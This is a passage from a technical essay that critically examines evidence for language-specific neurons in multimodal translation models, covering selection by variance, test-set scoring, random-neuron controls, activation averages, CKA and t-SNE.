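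S also counts as general, although it has little effect on the loss for any pair. T has the same variance as Q and would be labeled specific, although its scores differ by only a few percent.

Sorting by variance therefore tends to put strong neurons in the specific group. If researchers then compare the two groups by fine-tuning them, the specific group may do better simply because its neurons have more influence on the output. Dividing the variance by the squared average would separate selectivity from strength, provided that researchers first excluded neurons with low average scores, such as S.

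Differences in difficulty between language pairs can also raise the variance, because gradients tend to be larger where the model predicts badly. Suppose the third pair is much harder than the others, and every neuron's gradient on it triples. P's scores become 5, 5 and 15, and its variance rises to 22.2, twice that of Q, although its activations haven't changed. The tasks in Li and colleagues' study differ in difficulty. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 28.4 on one and 63.3 on another by METEOR, a measure similar to BLEU that also counts synonyms as matches.

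### The ratio decides the counts

Zhu and colleagues label a fixed share of each layer's neurons as general, so the counts aren't evidence about the model, as with LAPE's 1% cutoff. If that share is 90%, a layer of Qwen2.5-VL-7B will always have about 1,894 specific neurons, even if its weights are random. Li and colleagues also use a fixed share but don't report what it is.

Wei and colleagues define general neurons by a variance threshold, which could yield many specific neurons in one model and few in another. In their experiments, however, they fix the ratio of specific to general neurons at 1:9. They support this choice with a plot in which the first 10% of neurons in each layer have high variance and the other 90% have stable scores. But the first neurons in a list sorted by variance always have the highest variance. The plot would support a cut at 10% only if the variance dropped sharply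 there.

Xie and colleagues chose what share of neurons to label specific by trying several values and keeping the one that gave the best translations. The average BLEU score was 29.94 with 20% of neurons labeled specific, 30.11 with 10% and 29.64 with 5%. Doubling the share from 10% to 20% lowered the score by only 0.17 points, so these results are weak evidence that the true share is near 10%.

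A 1:9 ratio also leaves few neurons frozen in the selected layers. Wei and colleagues trained on six language pairs, and for each pair they updated the general neurons and that pair's specific ones. If the specific neurons are divided evenly among the pairs, training on each pair updates about 92% of the neurons in a selected layer. Most of the parameters that stay fixed are in layers that were not selected.

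### LLaVA-NeuMT's small margins

LLaVA-NeuMT translates English captions into French, Czech, German, Latvian, Hindi and Turkish, using the image as extra context. It builds on LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open vision-language model. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model, then selected the layers whose activations had changed most. A "layer" here appears to be a single weight matrix, since the top 40% comes to 108 layers, and the neurons include units in attention components.

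On the first of two datasets, ordinary fine-tuning scored 53.3 BLEU on average, while LLaVA-NeuMT scored 53.4 with 40% of the layers and 54.3 with 80%. On the second dataset, ordinary fine-tuning scored 58.0, while LLaVA-NeuMT scored 58.3 with 40% and 59.7 with 80%. At 40%, the method roughly matched ordinary fine-tuning while training fewer parameters. It was clearly better only at 80%, by 1.0 point on the first dataset and 1.7 on the second.

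These comparisons mix the choice of layers with the choice of neurons. A better test of the neuron labels is Wei and colleagues' run on the first dataset with all layers selected and the 1:9 split kept. It scored 54.1, 0.8 points above ordinary fine-tuning. In their table, training only the general neurons scored 53.3 and training only the specific ones scored 53.7, but they give the opposite order in the text. The order is uncertain because the gaps are small and they did not repeat the runs.

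### MNAFT step by step

MNAFT reports much larger gains, on the harder problem of image translation. Li and colleagues ran their main experiments on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, with six tasks from four datasets:

- ECOIT, Chinese to English, has product pictures from the shopping site Taobao.
- IIMT, German to English and French to English, has sentences drawn on plain backgrounds of random colours.
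- MIT-10M, German to English and English to German, has images from real-world sources.
- OPUS-MIT-5M, English to Chinese, uses sentence pairs sampled from OPUS, a large collection of translated text.

Each task had 100,000 training items and 100 test items. The method gives the model prompts such as "What is the text in the picture?" and requests to translate, then computes each neuron's Taylor score on each task. It sums the scores in each layer and selects the highest-scoring layers in the vision encoder and in the language model. Within each selected layer, it sorts neurons into general and specific by variance.

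Fine-tuning then updates only some of the weights. For a neuron $i$ in a selected layer, the method multiplies the gradient of its weights by a mask

$$M[i] = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } i \text{ is general, or specific to the current task} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

so neurons specific to other tasks stay as they were, as do all layers outside the selection. The general neurons do change. Li and colleagues describe the method as preserving the knowledge in these neurons, but the mask protects only the neurons it leaves out.

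The vision encoder runs before the user's request enters the model, so the target language can affect a vision neuron's gradient but not its activation. The neuron's score can therefore vary between tasks because the pictures differ or because the loss responds differently to the neuron, but not because the neuron responds to the target language.

The table shows the METEOR scores. LoRA, a popular alternative to full fine-tuning that needs less compute, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them.

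| Task | Before fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | MNAFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ECOIT, Chinese–English | 44.8 | 68.5 | 62.2 | 75.1 |
| IIMT, German–English | 46.5 | 54.6 | 56.9 | 67.9 |
| IIMT, French–English | 49.4 | 59.9 | 60.5 | 67.0 |
| MIT-10M, German–English | 28.4 | 62.6 | 57.1 | 79.8 |
| MIT-10M, English–German | 31.3 | 50.0 | 46.1 | 54.7 |
| OPUS-MIT-5M, English–Chinese | 63.3 | 65.5 | 66.7 | 75.2 |

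Li and colleagues also tested three other methods that train few parameters. MNAFT beat the best of the other fine-tuning methods by 2.7 points (French to English) to 17.2 points (German to English on MIT-10M). It had the highest BLEU score on five of the six tasks, but on IIMT German to English it scored 38.0 and LoRA scored 38.4. It also beat full fine-tuning and LoRA on all six tasks with two larger models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and a version of LLaVA-NeXT. Training with MNAFT on ECOIT took 7.0 hours and 20.8 GB of memory, compared with 9.2 hours and 94.3 GB for full fine-tuning.

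With 100 test items per task, the smaller differences are uncertain. If scores on individual items have a standard deviation of 25 points, which is a guess, the average over 100 items has a standard error of 2.5. Chance could then easily explain a lead of 2.7 points, but not a lead of 17 points.

### The ablation table

Li and colleagues also trained versions of MNAFT with parts left out. These are the METEOR scores on two of the tasks:

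| What they fine-tuned | ECOIT | OPUS-MIT-5M |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full method (general and specific neurons) | 75.1 | 75.2 |
| Specific neurons only | 61.7 | 66.5 |
| General neurons only | 51.8 | 65.9 |
| All layers, no selection of neurons | 61.6 | 67.2 |
| Language layers only | 58.7 | 66.5 |
| Vision layers only | 57.3 | 65.9 |

On ECOIT, using only the specific neurons gave a score almost ten points higher than using only the general ones. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that specific neurons capture the details that translation needs. But on OPUS-MIT-5M the difference is 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. A simpler explanation for the ECOIT result is that sorting by variance puts strong neurons in the specific group.

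Zhu and colleagues found the opposite order. Training only the general neurons of BLOOM-7B gave 28.15 BLEU on English-to-French translation, while training only the specific neurons gave 22.27. They say the likely reason is that the specific group had just 10% of the parameters in the selected layers. In both studies, the groups differ in more than whether their neurons are general or specific, so neither result shows which kind matters more for translation.

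Li and colleagues describe the version in the "all layers" row as fine-tuning all neurons in the vision and language layers, which sounds much like full fine-tuning. Yet it scored 61.6 on ECOIT, while full fine-tuning scored 68.5. Either the two runs differed in a way the paper doesn't explain, or results vary by several points from run to run. Either way, a gap of this size between two rows of the table may have little to do with neuron labels.

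### Choosing neurons on the test set

Li and colleagues computed the Taylor scores on the test set, the same 100 items per task that they used to measure translation quality. They argue that this causes no bias because computing the scores doesn't update any weights. They compare it to pruning methods that use a small reference set to decide which neurons to keep.

This defence is not convincing. The Taylor score depends on the loss, which can't be computed without the correct translations, so the test answers influenced which layers and neurons the method trained. Choosing what to train is part of fitting a model, even if no weights change at that stage. The comparison with pruning doesn't support the defence either, because pruning doesn't have to use the test set as its reference set. Molchanov and colleagues pruned their networks on training data and reported results on separate data.

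The bias is probably small compared with a lead of 17 points, because the weights were trained on 100,000 other items. It could matter more for the narrower leads, especially since the rival fine-tuning methods did not use the test answers. Scoring the neurons on 100 training items would have avoided the problem and taken only two or three minutes per dataset.

Using so few items also makes the labels less reliable. A neuron's average score on 100 items depends partly on which items were sampled, so its scores would differ somewhat between tasks even if it mattered equally to all of them. Repeating the sort on a different 100 items would show how many neurons keep their labels.

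### Would random neurons do as well?

Even a large and unbiased gain from fine-tuning would be only indirect evidence for the labels, because fine-tuning changes what neurons do. If training a group of neurons improves German translation, those neurons were useful to train, but they may have had nothing to do with German beforehand. Training fewer parameters can also improve results by limiting *overfitting*, where a model learns the quirks of its training data, and almost any small group of neurons might provide that benefit.

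The obvious control is to train a random group of the same size. Li and colleagues' ablation table has no such row. Gurgurov, Bäumel and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models*, did include one in a study of text-only models. They used LAPE to find neurons for 12 languages with little training data, such as Maltese and Welsh, and fine-tuned only those neurons. For comparison, they fine-tuned equally many random neurons. These are the averages for Llama-3.1-8B:

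| Test | Before | Random neurons | LAPE neurons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Translation into English (FLORES) | 28.82 | 30.95 | 31.37 |
| Translation from English (FLORES) | 11.62 | 15.84 | 16.57 |
| Reading comprehension | 66.52 | 59.82 | 66.84 |
| Topic classification | 40.89 | 34.07 | 44.94 |
| Average of all six target-language tests | 29.56 | 29.89 | 33.02 |

In translation, the random neurons achieved about 85% of the gain. On a second set of translations into English, they did slightly better than the LAPE neurons, 24.52 against 24.34. The LAPE neurons had a large advantage only in comprehension and classification, where training random neurons made the model worse. Training the LAPE neurons also preserved the model's general abilities in English, while training random neurons lowered its score from 63.1 to 58.8. So the main benefit of choosing language neurons seems to have been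 less damage to other abilities.

MNAFT was tested only on translation, where random neurons did almost as well. A random group might therefore achieve much of MNAFT's gain too, although the models and methods differ too much to predict how much. MNAFT's advantage over full fine-tuning doesn't rule this out, because full fine-tuning can be a weak baseline. In Gurgurov and colleagues' study, it lowered the target-language average from 29.56 to 11.88.

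They spread their random control neurons evenly over all layers, whereas LAPE's neurons lay mostly in the upper ones, so some of the advantage may come from changing upper layers instead of lower ones. A stricter control for MNAFT would draw as many random neurons from each layer as MNAFT selects there. A second control could also match the specific neurons' average Taylor score, to test whether selecting by variance across tasks adds anything beyond selecting by average score.

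## Average activation and its change from layer to layer

Fine-tuning results are only indirect evidence for neuron labels, so Li and colleagues also plotted the activations themselves. For each of their six tasks, they plotted the average activation in every layer and the change from one layer to the next, which they call delta activation, separately for the vision encoder and the language model.

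### One name, many possible averages

Let $h_{\ell,i}(x,p)$ be the activation of neuron $i$ in layer $\ell$ at position $p$ of input $x$. The layer's average activation on a task is then

$$A_\ell = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \frac{1}{|P_x|}\sum_{p \in P_x} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_{\ell,i}(x,p)$$

where $X$ is the set of inputs, $P_x$ the set of positions counted in input $x$, and $n$ the number of neurons counted. This is one reasonable definition. Li and colleagues give no formula in their text, and several choices can change the result.

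The average can use signed or absolute values. Two neurons that output +3 and −3 have a signed average of 0 and an absolute average of 3. If $h$ is the full activation $z$, each neuron's arbitrary scale affects both averages, and its arbitrary sign affects the signed one. Suppose a layer has two neurons. The first neuron's activation averages 5 on German and 1 on Chinese, and the second's averages 1 on German and 4 on Chinese. The table shows the layer's signed average in three versions of the model that produce the same output.

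| Version of the model | German | Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original weights | 3 | 2.5 |
| First neuron's sign flipped | −2 | 1.5 |
| Second neuron's activations ten times larger | 7.5 | 20.5 |

German has the higher average only with the original weights. Absolute values would fix the second row but not the third.

A layer's average activation also depends on which tokens are counted. Suppose a layer averages 0.5 on 400 image tokens and 2 on 40 text tokens, which gives 0.64 overall. Doubling the picture's width and height would raise the number of image tokens to 1,600 and lower the average to 0.54, even if the neurons responded to each kind of token as before. The IIMT images measure 512 by 512 pixels, which comes to about 330 image tokens in Qwen2.5-VL. Tasks with larger or smaller pictures have a different mix of image and text tokens. Researchers can avoid this problem by averaging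 the two kinds separately. They also have to decide whether to count the translation that the model writes or only its input.

The average may cover all neurons in a layer or only a labeled group, and researchers may rescale the results before plotting them. If they rescale each layer so that the task with the lowest average is at 0 and the task with the highest is at 1, a layer whose averages range from 0.100 to 0.102 appears to have the same spread as one whose averages range from 1 to 10.

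### What Li and colleagues read from the profiles

According to Li and colleagues, the English-to-Chinese task from OPUS-MIT-5M has much higher activation than the other tasks in certain layers of the vision encoder. In certain layers of the language model, activation is higher for the Chinese-to-English task from ECOIT. They take these differences as evidence of specialization. The delta plots peak in different layers for different tasks, with a sharp peak for OPUS-MIT-5M in the vision encoder. Li and colleagues suggest that this peak marks a large shift in representation, possibly related to visual features of that dataset.

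Since the request enters the model only after the encoder, the differences in the encoder must come from the images. In the language model, ECOIT might stand out because of its Chinese text, product vocabulary, text length or image size. With 100 items per task, chance will also produce some gaps. But even a large and reliable gap between two tasks would be weak evidence about whether individual neurons specialize.

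### What the average leaves out

Suppose a layer has four neurons with activations (4, 0, 0, 0) on German and (0, 0, 0, 4) on Chinese. The languages share no active neurons, so the specialization is complete, yet both averages are 1. Now suppose the activations are (1, 1, 1, 1) on German and (3, 3, 3, 3) on Chinese. The averages differ threefold, but both languages use all four neurons in the same proportions. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to compare languages neuron by neuron, as LAPE does.

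A few extreme values can also dominate the average. If a layer has 1,000 neurons at 0.1 and one more at 100, the average is about 0.2, and the single neuron accounts for half of it. If that neuron drops to 50 on another task and the others stay the same, the layer's average falls by a quarter, while the median remains 0.1.

### Very large activations

Real models have such values. Yang, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Mitigating Quantization Errors Due to Activation Spikes in GLU-Based LLMs*, ran 512 text samples through several language models with gated blocks and recorded the largest values at each step. A few early and late layers had very large neuron activations, but only on a couple of tokens, such as the marker that opens the text, or the first newline or apostrophe. In Mistral-7B, they compared each token's largest value going into each of 128 weight matrices or groups of matrices. In three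 of these, the most extreme token's value was more than 49 times the median token's.

The residual stream has even larger outliers. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024), Sun, Chen and colleagues ran a short text through LLaMA2-7B and examined the roughly 40,000 values in the residual stream after a middle layer. The median absolute value was 0.2, but the four largest were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. These four add about 0.14 to the average absolute value. Because they occur only on the first token and the first full stop or newline, they would add about half as much in a text twice as long. Two tasks could therefore have different averages only because one has longer inputs.

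These large values are important to the model but carry almost no information about the input. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set the four values to zero in one early layer, average accuracy on five tests fell from 69% to 37%. When they instead replaced each value with its average over 100 other texts, accuracy stayed the same. The model uses these values as constants, so high activation in a layer doesn't mean the layer is doing something specific to the task.

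They can also produce sharp peaks in a delta plot. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found that one or two early blocks add these values to the residual stream and a few late blocks cancel them. In Qwen2.5-7B, a text-only relative of the model in Li and colleagues' study, the values appear in the feed-forward blocks of layers 4 and 5 and disappear in the last two of the 28 layers. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced the start of the process to a single number in the input of one feed-forward block. The number's position is fixed for a given model. A profile of the residual stream may therefore jump at the same layers for German, Chinese or any other text.

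Vision encoders similarly produce unusually long vectors for some image patches, mainly in uninformative areas such as plain backgrounds. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) found that fewer than ten neurons in the sixth layer of one encoder, OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, seemed to cause these long vectors. The IIMT images have plain backgrounds by design, while product photographs may have few plain areas. If Qwen2.5-VL's encoder has similar neurons, the amount of plain background could change a layer's average activation independently of text or language.

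### Growth with depth

Comparing the averages of different layers raises a further problem, because the residual stream tends to grow. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a short derivation. If each component adds a vector of length 1 in an independent random direction, the expected squared length after $L$ additions is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big\lVert \sum_{l=1}^{L} v_l \Big\rVert^2\Big] = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert v_l \rVert^2\big] = L$$

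so the length grows roughly as $\sqrt{L}$. The language model in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL has 28 attention components and 28 feed-forward blocks, which would give a length of about 7.5. If all 56 vectors pointed the same way, the length would be 56. Real additions differ in length and partly align, so actual growth varies between models.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured the growth of the residual stream in Llama 3.1 70B on ten maths problems. The stream grew rapidly, while the vectors that layers added to it grew more slowly. They therefore divided the length of each layer's addition by the length of the stream it was added to. This ratio stayed fairly steady in the first half of the model, dropped sharply around the middle and rose again in the last few layers. An average of the residual stream's absolute values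 would mostly show its accumulated growth rather than this pattern.

Before the residual stream reaches the neurons in each feed-forward block, the model normalizes the vector at each position to a standard length and multiplies each element by a learned number, the *gain*. Yang and colleagues found that, because of this step, the size of the residual stream does not predict the size of the values inside a block. But in *LayerRoPE*, Srivastava and Kanan (2026) examined 16 language models and found that the gains before feed-forward blocks tend to grow from layer to layer.

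If the gain doubles, both dot products in a gated neuron double, so the neuron's output is about four times as large when the gate is strongly positive. Larger gains alone could therefore give later layers higher average activation, although differences in their weights may offset this. Comparing two tasks within one layer avoids the problem because the layer applies the same gains and weights to both.

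### Image tokens and text tokens

Image tokens enter the language model as much longer vectors than text tokens. *The Unseen Bias* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2025) measured an average vector length of 56.88 for image tokens and 0.86 for text tokens at the input to Qwen2.5-VL's language model. At those averages, 40 text tokens alongside 400 image tokens would supply about 0.15% of the total length. The gap can persist inside the language model. *LatentLens* (2026) found that image tokens were longer than text tokens in nine combinations of vision encoders and language models, often by a factor of 10 to 100.

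Normalization largely removes this gap before the vectors reach the neurons, but the gap still affects how quickly a token's representation changes. Suppose a layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to the existing one. A text token of length 0.86 turns by about 49 degrees, while an image token of length 56.88 turns by about 1 degree. Li, Xue and colleagues confirmed that image tokens change direction more slowly than text tokens in Qwen2.5-VL and several other models. The exception was Ovis 2.5, whose image and text tokens changed direction at similar rates despite a large gap in length, so length isn't the only factor.

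### Delta activation

The simplest definition of delta activation is the difference between two layer averages:

$$\Delta_\ell = A_\ell - A_{\ell-1}$$

Under this definition, delta activation adds no information to the averages because it is calculated from them. A peak in the delta plot is a large change in the average from one layer to the next, so the two plots are not independent evidence of specialization. For example, if four layers average 1, 1, 3 and 1, the deltas are 0, +2 and −2. With absolute differences, the one unusual layer would appear as two large changes.

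The representation can also change when the delta is zero. If the residual stream goes from (4, 0, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 0, 4), the delta is 0 even though the direction has changed completely. If it goes from (1, 1, 1, 1) to (3, 3, 3, 3), the delta is 2, but the direction is unchanged. After normalization, both vectors in the second example would give the next block the same input, apart from the gains. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) makes the same point about models that normalize before each block, where the next block's computation depends far more on the vector's direction than on its length.

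Another possible definition takes the difference for each neuron before averaging. The new information this adds would be meaningless, because neuron 7 in one layer and neuron 7 in the next have different input and output weights and share a number only because of the order in which the computer stores them. Shuffling the neurons of one layer, together with their weights, would change this delta but not the model's output. Element-by-element differences do make sense for the residual stream, because each layer adds to the same vector, so its elements correspond from layer to layer.

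### Measuring changes of direction

For the residual stream, *cosine similarity* is a better measure of change:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. It is 0 for the change from (4, 0, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 0, 4), and 1 for the change from (1, 1, 1, 1) to (3, 3, 3, 3).

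Csordás and colleagues also calculated the cosine between what a layer adds and the residual stream it adds to. A positive value suggests that the layer strengthens what is already there, a negative value suggests that it erases some of it, and a value of zero suggests that it adds something new. In Llama 3.1 70B, after the first few layers, those in the rest of the first half mostly erased what was there, and the model switched abruptly to strengthening near the middle, a pattern that an average of activations could not have shown.

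Massive activations can distort cosine similarity too. If two vectors each have the same element at 2,622 and their other 4,095 elements are around 0.2 in size, their cosine similarity is above 0.999 however much those other elements differ. Researchers should therefore leave out tokens with massive activations or report them separately.

Cosine similarity can't compare the neurons of two layers, because the order of neurons within each layer is arbitrary. *Centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced as a way to compare networks, avoids this problem by comparing how similar the inputs are to one another in each layer. If one layer represents two German sentences similarly and a Chinese sentence differently, CKA measures how closely another layer matches that pattern, whichever neurons it uses.

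Let $X$ be a table of activations in one layer, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, and $Y$ the same for another layer. After subtracting each column's mean, the simplest version of CKA, which *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) writes out, is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert X^{\top} Y \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top} X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^{\top} Y \rVert_F}$$

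where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score ranges from 0 to 1. Shuffling the neurons or multiplying all activations in a layer by the same number leaves it unchanged. The layers can have different numbers of neurons, but the inputs must be the same.

CKA is misleading when there are many neurons and few inputs. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) shows that, for a fixed number of inputs, the score approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows, whether or not the layers are similar. With 100 inputs and two layers of 18,944 neurons that output independent random noise, the score would be about 0.99. Real neurons are correlated, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Researchers can account for it by shuffling the order of the inputs for one layer many times and checking whether the real score is higher than the shuffled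 ones.

### Transfer neurons

Cosine similarity and CKA measure how much a representation changes, but not whether it moves towards a particular language, such as German. Tezuka and Inoue designed a score that measures how far each neuron moves the residual stream towards a given language. They tested it on three text-only models with English, Japanese, Korean, Dutch and Italian sentences.

Like Tang and colleagues, they suppose that early layers move a sentence's representation into a region that all languages share, and late layers move it back into a region specific to its language. They call the neurons responsible *transfer neurons*. Type-1 neurons move the residual stream into the shared region, and Type-2 neurons move it towards the region for a specific language.

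To find Japanese Type-2 neurons, the method first averages the residual stream at the last token of many Japanese sentences. This gives a centre $C^\ell$ for Japanese in each layer. For Type-1 neurons, the centre is the average over Japanese sentences and their English translations. The score of neuron $i$ is then

$$\mathrm{Score}_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \Big[\cos\big(r_k + z_{i,k}\, w_{\text{out},i},\; C^\ell\big) - \cos\big(r_k,\; C^\ell\big)\Big]$$

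where $r_k$ is the residual stream for sentence $k$ just before the feed-forward block, and $z_{i,k}\, w_{\text{out},i}$ is what the neuron adds to it. A positive score means that the neuron moves the residual stream closer to the centre.

Suppose the residual stream is (1, 0) and the Japanese centre lies in the direction (0, 1). A neuron that adds (0, 1) raises the cosine from 0 to 0.71, so it scores 0.71. One that adds (0, −1) scores −0.71, and one that adds (1, 0) scores 0. All three could have the same activation, and an average of activations would then not distinguish them.

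Tezuka and Inoue searched layers 1–20 for Type-1 neurons and layers 21–32 for Type-2 neurons, and kept the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons of each type for each language. In LLaMA3-8B, most Type-2 neurons were in the last layer. The top 100 for each language were also fairly selective. Language accounted for 40% of the variance in their activation for Japanese, 33% for Korean, 27% for Dutch and 19% for Italian. For the top 100 Type-1 neurons, it accounted for 16% in Japanese and at most 5% in the other languages. Many Type-1 neurons were also on the lists for several languages. For example, 75% of those on the Dutch or Italian list were on both.

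A neuron can help move Dutch sentences into the shared region without responding specifically to Dutch, so searching only for language-selective neurons would not identify it.

Tezuka and Inoue then switched off the 1,000 Type-1 neurons, about 0.2% of all neurons in LLaMA3-8B, and tested the model on factual questions it had originally answered fairly well. They measured how much the words of its answers overlapped with those of the correct answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. As a control, they switched off 1,000 random neurons from the same layers.

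| Language | Original score | Change without Type-1 neurons | Change without random neurons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Japanese | 0.66 | −0.15 | −0.01 |
| Dutch | 0.64 | −0.41 | −0.03 |
| Korean | 0.64 | −0.06 | −0.01 |
| Italian | 0.64 | −0.49 | −0.04 |

The Type-1 neurons clearly matter more than random ones. Surprisingly, Dutch and Italian lost the most accuracy, even though they start out close to English in this model and should depend less on neurons that move them into an English-like region. The neurons may therefore do something else that question answering requires, besides moving sentences between regions.

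The method also scores each neuron separately, so it can miss groups of neurons that move the residual stream only in combination. And it assumes that the region for English is the shared region. To apply it to image translation, researchers could ask a vision-language model to translate the same pictures into different languages, and calculate a centre for each language from the residual stream just before the model writes its translation.

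### Using profiles to choose layers

Layer profiles are still useful because they can narrow a search from hundreds of thousands of neurons to a few layers, and they require only ordinary runs of the model. Fan and colleagues used a related profile, the share of neurons active in each layer, to choose which layers to train.

Jiang and colleagues' study of vision encoders shows how such a search can continue. They first plotted the length of the longest patch vector in each layer, averaged over 1,000 images, and found a jump after the sixth layer's feed-forward block. They then calculated each neuron's average activation in that layer, once at the patch with the longest vector and once at a randomly chosen ordinary patch. This comparison pointed to fewer than ten neurons. By changing the activations of ten such neurons, they could move the long vectors to whichever patches they chose. Changing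 random neurons had little effect.

A search for language neurons would need similar comparisons. The peak should remain when researchers use the median instead of the mean, leave out tokens with massive activations, and average image and text tokens separately. It should also be larger than chance would produce. To test this, they could pool the items from all tasks, repeatedly divide them at random into groups of 100, and recalculate the profiles each time. This would show how large the gaps between groups get by chance.

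Researchers who pick the layer with the largest gap should compare that gap with the largest gap in any layer of each random division, not with the typical gap in the chosen layer, because one of 28 layers will often stand out by chance. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that when a score based on a measure such as CKA is the maximum over many layers, also taking the maximum within each shuffle can reverse a trend across models of different sizes.

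Random divisions can't show whether a real gap comes from language or from the pictures, but researchers could test this by using the same pictures in every condition and changing only the requested language. The encoder's activations would then be identical, and any gap in the language model would come from the request or the translation. If a layer's gap appeared in the original tasks but disappeared in this test, it would be a poor reason to look for language neurons there.

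## What a t-SNE plot of activations preserves and what it distorts

t-SNE compares whole activation patterns and places similar ones close together on a plane, so a plot can distinguish patterns such as (4, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 4), which a layer average cannot. Li and colleagues made four such plots and consider them strong evidence that their specific neurons specialize.

### Inputs as points, or neurons as points

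Suppose researchers record 1,000 neurons on 600 inputs. They get a table with 600 rows and 1,000 columns, and can plot either the rows or the columns.

In a plot of the rows, each point is an input, described by the activations of all 1,000 neurons. Separate clusters for German and Chinese inputs would mean that the neurons, taken together, respond differently to the two languages, but the plot can't show how many individual neurons do.

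If researchers plot the columns, each point is a neuron, described by its activations on the 600 inputs. They can use this plot to examine whether neurons come in distinct kinds. The neurons should form separate groups if "language-specific" and "general" are natural categories, and one continuous cloud if selectivity varies by degrees. In the second case, any cutoff between the two labels would be arbitrary.

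The arbitrary scale of each neuron affects both plots. A neuron with activations ten times larger than the others' contributes a hundred times as much to the squared distance between two inputs, so it can determine where the inputs appear. Researchers can prevent this by first standardizing each neuron's activations (subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation).

### Li and colleagues' four plots

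The four plots show activations in the last layers of the vision encoder and the language model, with separate plots for specific and general neurons. Li and colleagues describe the plots as follows.

| | Specific neurons | General neurons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language model | Clear clusters that match the tasks | More mixed, with some loose groupings |
| Vision encoder | Clusters that match the tasks, but less distinct | More diffuse |

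They conclude that specific neurons capture features of particular tasks and that general neurons hold broader knowledge. Because the vision clusters are looser, they suggest that visual features are less tied to individual languages. They also note that, among the language model's specific neurons, the German-to-English and French-to-English clusters appear closer together than those for tasks with different languages, and take this as a sign that the neurons have learned about particular languages. Their example of tasks with different languages is odd, because Chinese to English and English to Chinese involve the same two languages in opposite directions.

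Li and colleagues don't say what a point represents, but it is presumably an input, since they describe clusters of tasks. They also don't report how they combined the hundreds of token positions in an input, which settings they used, or any numerical measure of separation.

### How t-SNE works

Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) in 2008. Suppose six inputs form two groups of three. The squared distance between two inputs (the sum of the squared differences in their activations) is 1 within a group and 4 between groups.

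1. **Neighbour probabilities.** For each input $x_i$, the method gives every other input $x_j$ a probability that falls quickly with distance:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(-\lVert x_i - x_k \rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}$$

If $2\sigma_i^2 = 1$, each of the two inputs in the same group gets a probability of 0.465, and each of the three in the other group gets 0.023.

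2. **Perplexity.** The width $\sigma_i$ decides how far an input's neighbourhood extends. The method sets it separately for each input, so that the *perplexity* $2^{H_i}$ equals a number the user has chosen. Here $H_i$ is the entropy of the input's neighbour probabilities in bits. Perplexity is roughly the effective number of neighbours. It is 30 if 30 inputs share the probability equally, and about 2.6 in the example. A common default is 30.

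3. **Symmetry.** The method averages the two directions to get one value per pair, $p_{ij} = (p_{j|i} + p_{i|j})/2n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs.

4. **Similarities on the plane.** Each input gets a position $y_i$ on the plane, and the similarity of two positions is

$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1 + \lVert y_i - y_j \rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k \neq l} (1 + \lVert y_k - y_l \rVert^2)^{-1}}$$

This formula comes from Student's t-distribution, which gives the method its "t". Its value falls much more slowly with distance than the exponential in step 1, so two points with a low $p_{ij}$ have to be far apart on the plane to get an equally low $q_{ij}$.

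5. **Loss.** The method looks for positions that minimize the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the two sets of values differ:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \Vert Q) = \sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij} \log \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

Each term in the t-SNE loss is weighted by $p_{ij}$, so separating close neighbours adds a lot to the loss, while errors in the distances between inputs that were originally far apart add very little.

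6. **Optimization.** The positions usually start at random near the centre. The method then moves them in small steps that reduce the loss, which pulls together pairs with $p_{ij} > q_{ij}$ and pushes apart pairs with $p_{ij} < q_{ij}$. In the first steps it multiplies every $p_{ij}$ by a constant, a trick called *early exaggeration*. The stronger attraction creates tight clumps that can still move around easily. According to Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, Provably*, the constant was originally 4 and later 12.

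In the example, the loss reaches zero when all three inputs in each group sit on the same spot and the two spots are about 4.4 apart. The plot then shows no distance between inputs in the same group, although in the data they are half as far apart as inputs from different groups.

### When clusters in the data appear in the plot

Mathematicians have proved that t-SNE shows certain kinds of clusters. Linderman and Steinerberger showed that, during early exaggeration, the points of a well-defined cluster contract exponentially fast into a small ball. They thought it extremely unlikely that two clusters would contract to the same place, but didn't prove it.

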